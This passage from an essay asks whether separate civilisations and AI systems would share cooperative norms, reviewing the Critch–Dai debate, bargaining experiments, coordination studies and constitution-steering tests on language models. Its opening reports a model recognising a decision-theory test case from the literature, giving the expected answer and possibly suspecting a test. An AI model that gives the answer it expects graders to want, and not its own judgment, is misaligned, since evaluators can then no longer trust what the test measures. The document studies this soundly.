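A more serious problem is that the models have read the philosophical literature on these cases. When Mythos 5 answered the XOR blackmail question, it recognised the case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they recommend refusing, and inferred that this was the expected answer. It may also have suspected a test. Models could agree because they have read the same texts as easily as because they reason alike, and distant civilisations have not read those texts.

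Training could also push minds the other way. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that cause high reward, might teach models to follow causal decision theory. If so, a mind's conclusions about distant agents may depend on how it came to exist as well as on how intelligent it is, and two very capable civilisations could understand each other's theories perfectly and still decide differently.

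## Whether different civilisations would settle on the same norms

Two civilisations that both want to cooperate still gain little if they follow different rules, just as drivers who all want to avoid a crash will still crash if some keep left and others keep right. Critch expects some rules, including a rule against stealing, to be so easy to justify that any civilisation would find them.

### A civilisation with nobody to steal from

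Wei Dai objects that a civilisation might think stealing is good, because asking permission wastes resources, or might never treat it as a moral question. Dai compares such a civilisation to AI coding agents. Dai regularly shuts down agents that have gone in a wrong direction and takes back their resources, and the agents do the same to helpers they have started. The civilisation Dai imagines works the same way and consists of countless agents that share the goals of one central superintelligence. The civilisation took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war.

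If Dai is right, humans care about stealing because of two limitations. They can't make other people share their goals, so they have conflicts over who gets what. And a person who seizes a factory can't instantly create loyal workers to run it, which limits how much a thief can gain. A civilisation without these limitations would have much less use for a rule against stealing.

One commenter replied that coding agents are a special case because they are easy to replace. If each needed years of practice, as a human programmer does, people would give a struggling one hints or a new task. Dai answered that starting over is sometimes easier than rescuing an agent that has gone wrong. If advanced agents never needed to do this, they might hardly think about stealing.

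Critch asked how often Dai intervenes, counting every token (a short piece of text a model produces) as an opportunity. If Dai took over after more than half of the tokens, it would be strange to call the program a separate agent, and more natural to draw the boundary around the larger system. If Dai rarely took over, Critch wanted to know why. He also denied that he chose to discuss stealing because humans care about it. While working on a mathematical description of agents, he had noticed that wherever agents last, something tends to respect their boundaries, and only then looked for an English word for taking things out of somebody else's boundary.

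These replies deal fairly well with the example. By Critch's definition, theft has to upset expectations about who controls what. Everyone in Dai's civilisation expects the centre to reclaim resources whenever it likes, so doing so is no more theft than moving money from one pocket to another. The civilisation may also have neighbours, and a boundary to defend against them. It could probably still work out that most others would answer "bad" to Critch's question.

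More fundamentally, Dai doubted that other civilisations would be trying to agree on this question at all. Critch repeated that his claim concerns a hypothetical game and doesn't require them to be trying. Dai then asked whether the result is a norm in the usual sense. Critch replied that he uses "norm" for any statement of the right type, even one that nobody follows, such as that it is good to eat uranium with applesauce at a certain time on Tuesdays. He is fairly sure that nearly every cosmic Schelling norm has some adherents, though perhaps only a few.

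That is consistent, but an agent that wants partners has to know which norms they will judge it by. In an earlier example, an agent that gave up 2 points to win a partner worth 100 needed a chance of success above 2 per cent. If only a tenth of possible partners think about theft, the chance that somebody is there, watching and ready to reward good conduct, must be above 20 per cent. Critch has answered Dai's example but not this doubt, which becomes more serious if many civilisations are run from one centre, and nobody knows how many are.

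### Two fair rules and no agreement

Partners who ask the same question may still find several good answers. In a bargaining problem, for example, more than one agreement would leave everyone better off than no agreement, but the parties disagree about which is best.

Suppose A and B can develop an empty star system under either of two plans. If they follow different plans, they interfere with each other and both get nothing.

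| | A gets | B gets | Total | Worse-off side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Even plan | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Three reasonable ideas of fairness lead to three different choices. A civilisation that wants the largest total will choose the fast plan, and one that wants the best result for the worse-off side will choose the even plan. One that uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, will choose between the plans with a coin toss that both sides can see. Either plan alone gives a product of 4, but the coin toss gives A and B average gains of 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5.

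Neither side in this example is tempted to cheat. But if each is equally likely to follow the largest-total rule or the worse-off rule, they choose different plans half the time. A then averages 1.5 points and B 0.75. Each would do better if both always followed the plan it likes less, which would give A 2 points or B 1.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that parties can agree more easily if their positions are symmetrical, because every impartial rule then leads to the same choice, such as tossing a coin that both can see. Impartial rules also exclude some outcomes. For example, under no impartial rule would the parties choose an agreement that gives them 1 and 11 over one that gives them 15 and 10. They can still disagree about the remaining options, and civilisations with different needs and abilities will often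 be in asymmetrical positions.

Stastny and colleagues trained programs by trial and error on four games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins each had one obvious cooperative outcome, while the other two were bargaining problems. The researchers compared programs that had trained together with programs that had trained separately. In the games with one obvious cooperative outcome, separately trained programs usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games, separately trained programs did slightly worse than those trained together if they followed the same idea of fairness as each other, and much worse if they followed different ones.

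One of the learning methods that Stastny and colleagues tested had no built-in fairness rule. When they ran it several times on a repeated version of a game like the one above, different runs settled on different efficient outcomes. Programs from different runs then failed to coordinate, even though they had learned by the same method in the same game. Two civilisations that reason alike may therefore still end up with different customs.

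The other bargaining game shows how a disagreement about fairness can look like theft. A red player and a blue player move around a grid where coins appear in pairs. The players must step on one coin together to collect it, while the player whose colour matches the other coin can take it alone. They get the largest total by always collecting the shared coins, but this favours one of them. Someone who cares about equality will think the less favoured player should sometimes take a coin alone. Some programs classified such moves as defection and punished them, even though the other player was following an impartial rule. Two civilisations could make the same mistake about an asteroid.

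As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues designed programs that accept several fairness rules. If such a program finds that its partner is following a different rule, it chooses again from its own list, and it punishes only real defection. In the repeated bargaining game, coordination then failed only when the two players' lists had no rule in common. In the star-system example, two sides that accept both plans and choose again at random after each mismatch need two attempts on average. Neighbours 500 light years apart would have to wait 500 years to discover a mismatch. Isolated civilisations would never discover one, so they have only one attempt.

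Flexible agents are also easy to exploit. If B accepts either plan and A accepts only the fast one, they end up with the fast plan and B gets 1. Each side therefore has a reason to insist on the plan it prefers, as in the commitment races described earlier. If both insist, they get nothing. Stastny and colleagues conclude that programs like theirs can't avoid this trade-off.

The researchers' programs still had an easier task than civilisations would, because the programs had exact information about each other's payoffs and the researchers had written the short lists of fairness rules.

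### How people match one another

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested focal points by giving two groups the same open questions. One group answered however they liked, and the other tried to match a partner. When asked to name a flower, about 35 per cent of the first group and 67 per cent of the second said "rose". For a boy's name, the share choosing "John" rose from 9 to 50 per cent. For some questions the most popular answer changed, from 7 to 1 for a number and from blue to red for a colour. This supports Critch's claim that people who are trying to agree can settle on an answer that few would otherwise give. But the participants lived in the same country, and "John" is an obvious choice only to someone who knows how common the name is there.

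In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber asked questions closer to Critch's moral ones. Participants rated how socially appropriate certain acts were, and earned money if their rating matched the most common one in their group. In one situation, a person has $10 and can share it with someone who has nothing. In another, both have $5 and the first person can take the other's money. Participants judged taking the $5 more harshly than keeping the whole $10, although both acts leave the first person with $10 and the other with nothing.

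Krupka and Weber also found that the ratings helped to predict how people played such games for money. This is some evidence of a link between the verdicts people agree on and how they act. Critch's argument depends on that link but doesn't establish it. However, the participants already lived under the norms they were reporting, so they didn't need to work them out from general principles.

People find it harder to coordinate when their interests conflict even slightly. Crawford and colleagues (2008) gave pairs of people two options. If both players chose the same one, one got $5 and the other $5.10, and each option gave a different player the larger amount. The pairs matched less often than they would have by choosing at random. Schelling's players did better in his game of heads and tails, where most of those who would get the smaller share from heads still chose it. Focal points can evidently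 still work when interests conflict somewhat, but relying on them would be unwise when a norm favours one side.

People can also create a focal point through experience. In Alberti, Hargreaves Heap and Sugden's *The emergence of salience*, players faced a series of coordination games that were similar but never identical. At first they did no better than chance. Later they made matching choices about as often as people do when a game has an obvious focal point, apparently by choosing options that resembled ones that had worked before.

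Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, added a conflict of interest. Pairs of strangers played 30 rounds online without communicating. In each round, each player chose whether to press a button that took about 2 points from the other. If exactly one of them pressed it, both also got a bonus of about 5 points, which left the one who pressed with 7 and the other with 3. If neither pressed, each got 1 point, and if both pressed, they got no bonus.

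Before every round, the players saw a coloured die, which they could use like a traffic light. The obvious rule was to press when the die showed their own colour, but pressing when it showed the other player's colour would work just as well, and so would taking turns. Le Pargneux and colleagues built a model of a player who uses the partner's earlier choices to work out which tacit agreement the partner is following. In the first experiment, it predicted 67 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 61.5 per cent for a model of simple learning from rewards. But it was the best description of only 36 of the 118 participants, so many people seem to have played in other ways.

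Neighbouring civilisations could learn from each other in the same way. They might use the flickering of a star visible to both as their die, but each would have to watch the other's behaviour to learn how it interpreted the flickering. Isolated civilisations would get no such feedback and would be in the position of Alberti's players in the first game.

### Moral rules in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) look for norms that all human societies share. They argue that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. Using game theory, they identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting prior possession. They predict that every culture will consider all seven good.

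To test this, they searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, drawn from more than 600 sources according to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. They found 962 cases where it was clear whether one of the behaviours was considered morally good or bad, and in 961 it was considered good. The exception was on the Micronesian islands of Chuuk, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of others.

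This agreement is impressive and includes respect for possessions, but it isn't complete. Curry and colleagues found most of the seven norms in most of the societies. Where the accounts didn't mention a norm, the society may have lacked it or the anthropologist may not have recorded it. The theory is also hard to refute, because it allows a society to condemn cooperative behaviour that gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank.

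A species could follow all seven norms and still treat other civilisations badly. Helping one's group includes favouring it over others, and returning injuries includes revenge. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 cultures and 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. Only 5 of 10 foraging societies treated cheating as morally deviant. The shared norms are also very general. People everywhere may approve of dividing disputed resources, but A and B can't work out from this which plan to choose.

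Sixty human societies are much weaker evidence about other civilisations than 60 independent cases would be, because they share an evolutionary history. Curry and colleagues trace human cooperation to about 50 million years in which our primate ancestors lived in groups. Almost any beings who compete for resources would face some of the problems that Curry and colleagues describe, so a norm about possession may well be common elsewhere. A norm of helping kin is less likely to be common, because a civilisation of designed minds might have no relatives in the usual sense.

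### Conventions among language models

Researchers can watch conventions form from the beginning in groups of language models. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of models play a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a letter from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. They could remember only their last few games, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200.

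Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no initial preference. A large enough minority that always used a different letter could also overturn the existing convention.

This happened within connected groups, where each agent's choices eventually influence everyone else's. Two isolated groups may settle on different letters. If each has a 70 per cent chance of settling on one letter and a 30 per cent chance of another, they will agree only 58 per cent of the time. A shared bias makes agreement more likely. Groups built from copies of one model would naturally have similar biases, but civilisations with separate origins might not. Even models from different companies diverge on cooperation, as the comparison of 25 models in the previous section showed.

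The people in these experiments all belong to one species, and the language models learned from human writing. A model that condemns theft may be repeating its training data, so its agreement with humans is weak evidence that a mind with a separate origin would condemn it too. The programs that Stastny and colleagues trained are a partial exception, because they learned from points in simple games rather than from human writing. They usually cooperated when the game had one cooperative outcome but often failed to cooperate when it had several. On that very limited evidence, unrelated minds seem more likely to agree that they should not harm each other than to agree on how to share what they gain.

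### Steering models towards cosmic norms

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be better than humans at discovering what a cosmic host wants. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (artificial superintelligence) describes tests of a more modest question, whether a written constitution can make language models favour what such a host might want. The models read the constitution, a document about how an AI should act, before answering.

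The researcher started with 37 clauses modelled on an early constitution that Anthropic published for its models. Language models playing six delegates then proposed amendments to every clause. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five delegates represented human traditions, such as Kantian and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the norms of the host. A final step combined the amendments into two constitutions, with the probability of a cosmic host set at 10 per cent in one and 90 per cent in the other.

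The models then faced 30 invented dilemmas, in which they could favour human welfare, the reduction of suffering, or the host's norms (the cosmic option). Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic option 18 per cent of the time, two versions of Claude Opus 3 to 7 per cent, and two GPT models 0 to 11 per cent. The researcher also tried a constitution that tells models to choose policies that would suit any agent in any position, and doesn't mention aliens or simulations. The table shows the rise in cosmic choices, in percentage points, for three of the models that moved further under this constitution than under the 90 per cent one. Gemini 3 Flash, which isn't in the table, moved even further than Gemini 3 Pro.

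| Model | 90 per cent constitution | Constitution without cosmic content |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 | +26 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 | +20 |

Under the 90 per cent constitution, Claude Opus 4.6 moved by 3 points and GPT-5.1 moved away from the cosmic option. There were 30 dilemmas, so 3 points is about one dilemma and 17 points is about five. Most of the results come from only three runs.

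The researcher thinks Gemini was responding to the decision theory in the constitutions, since it moved further under the one without aliens or other cosmic content. But that constitution also lacked a rule giving absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which could explain some of the difference. The 90 per cent constitution also moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers to Oesterheld's Newcomb-like questions 29 points towards evidential decision theory. OLMo moved away from evidential decision theory on the same questions, so it may have been responding to the wording without following the reasoning.

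Models that read the same constitution also drew different conclusions from it. After reading it, Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, mostly choosing to reduce suffering instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose human welfare 14 points less often and the cosmic option 10 points more often. In one dilemma, an engine that was supposed to serve cosmic coordination made trillions of simulated beings suffer. A version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering decided against keeping the engine running, on the grounds that a policy of accepting such suffering would destroy the basis for cosmic coordination. The version that answers directly chose to keep it running.

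The researcher also had three models discuss the constitutions with one another. Gemini treated the 10 per cent constitution as if it put the host's probability at 90 per cent, and Claude and GPT corrected it with quotations. In one of the two discussions, Gemini never accepted the correction.

These tests measure how far models follow a text, not whether independent minds would discover the same norms. Language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, and each dilemma came with one option labelled as the cosmic one. A model that chooses this option may only be recognising a human idea of what aliens would want. The researcher suggests repeating the test with a constitution of similar length and structure but subtly scrambled content. If Gemini's answers shifted just as much, its reasoning about decision theory could not explain the shift.
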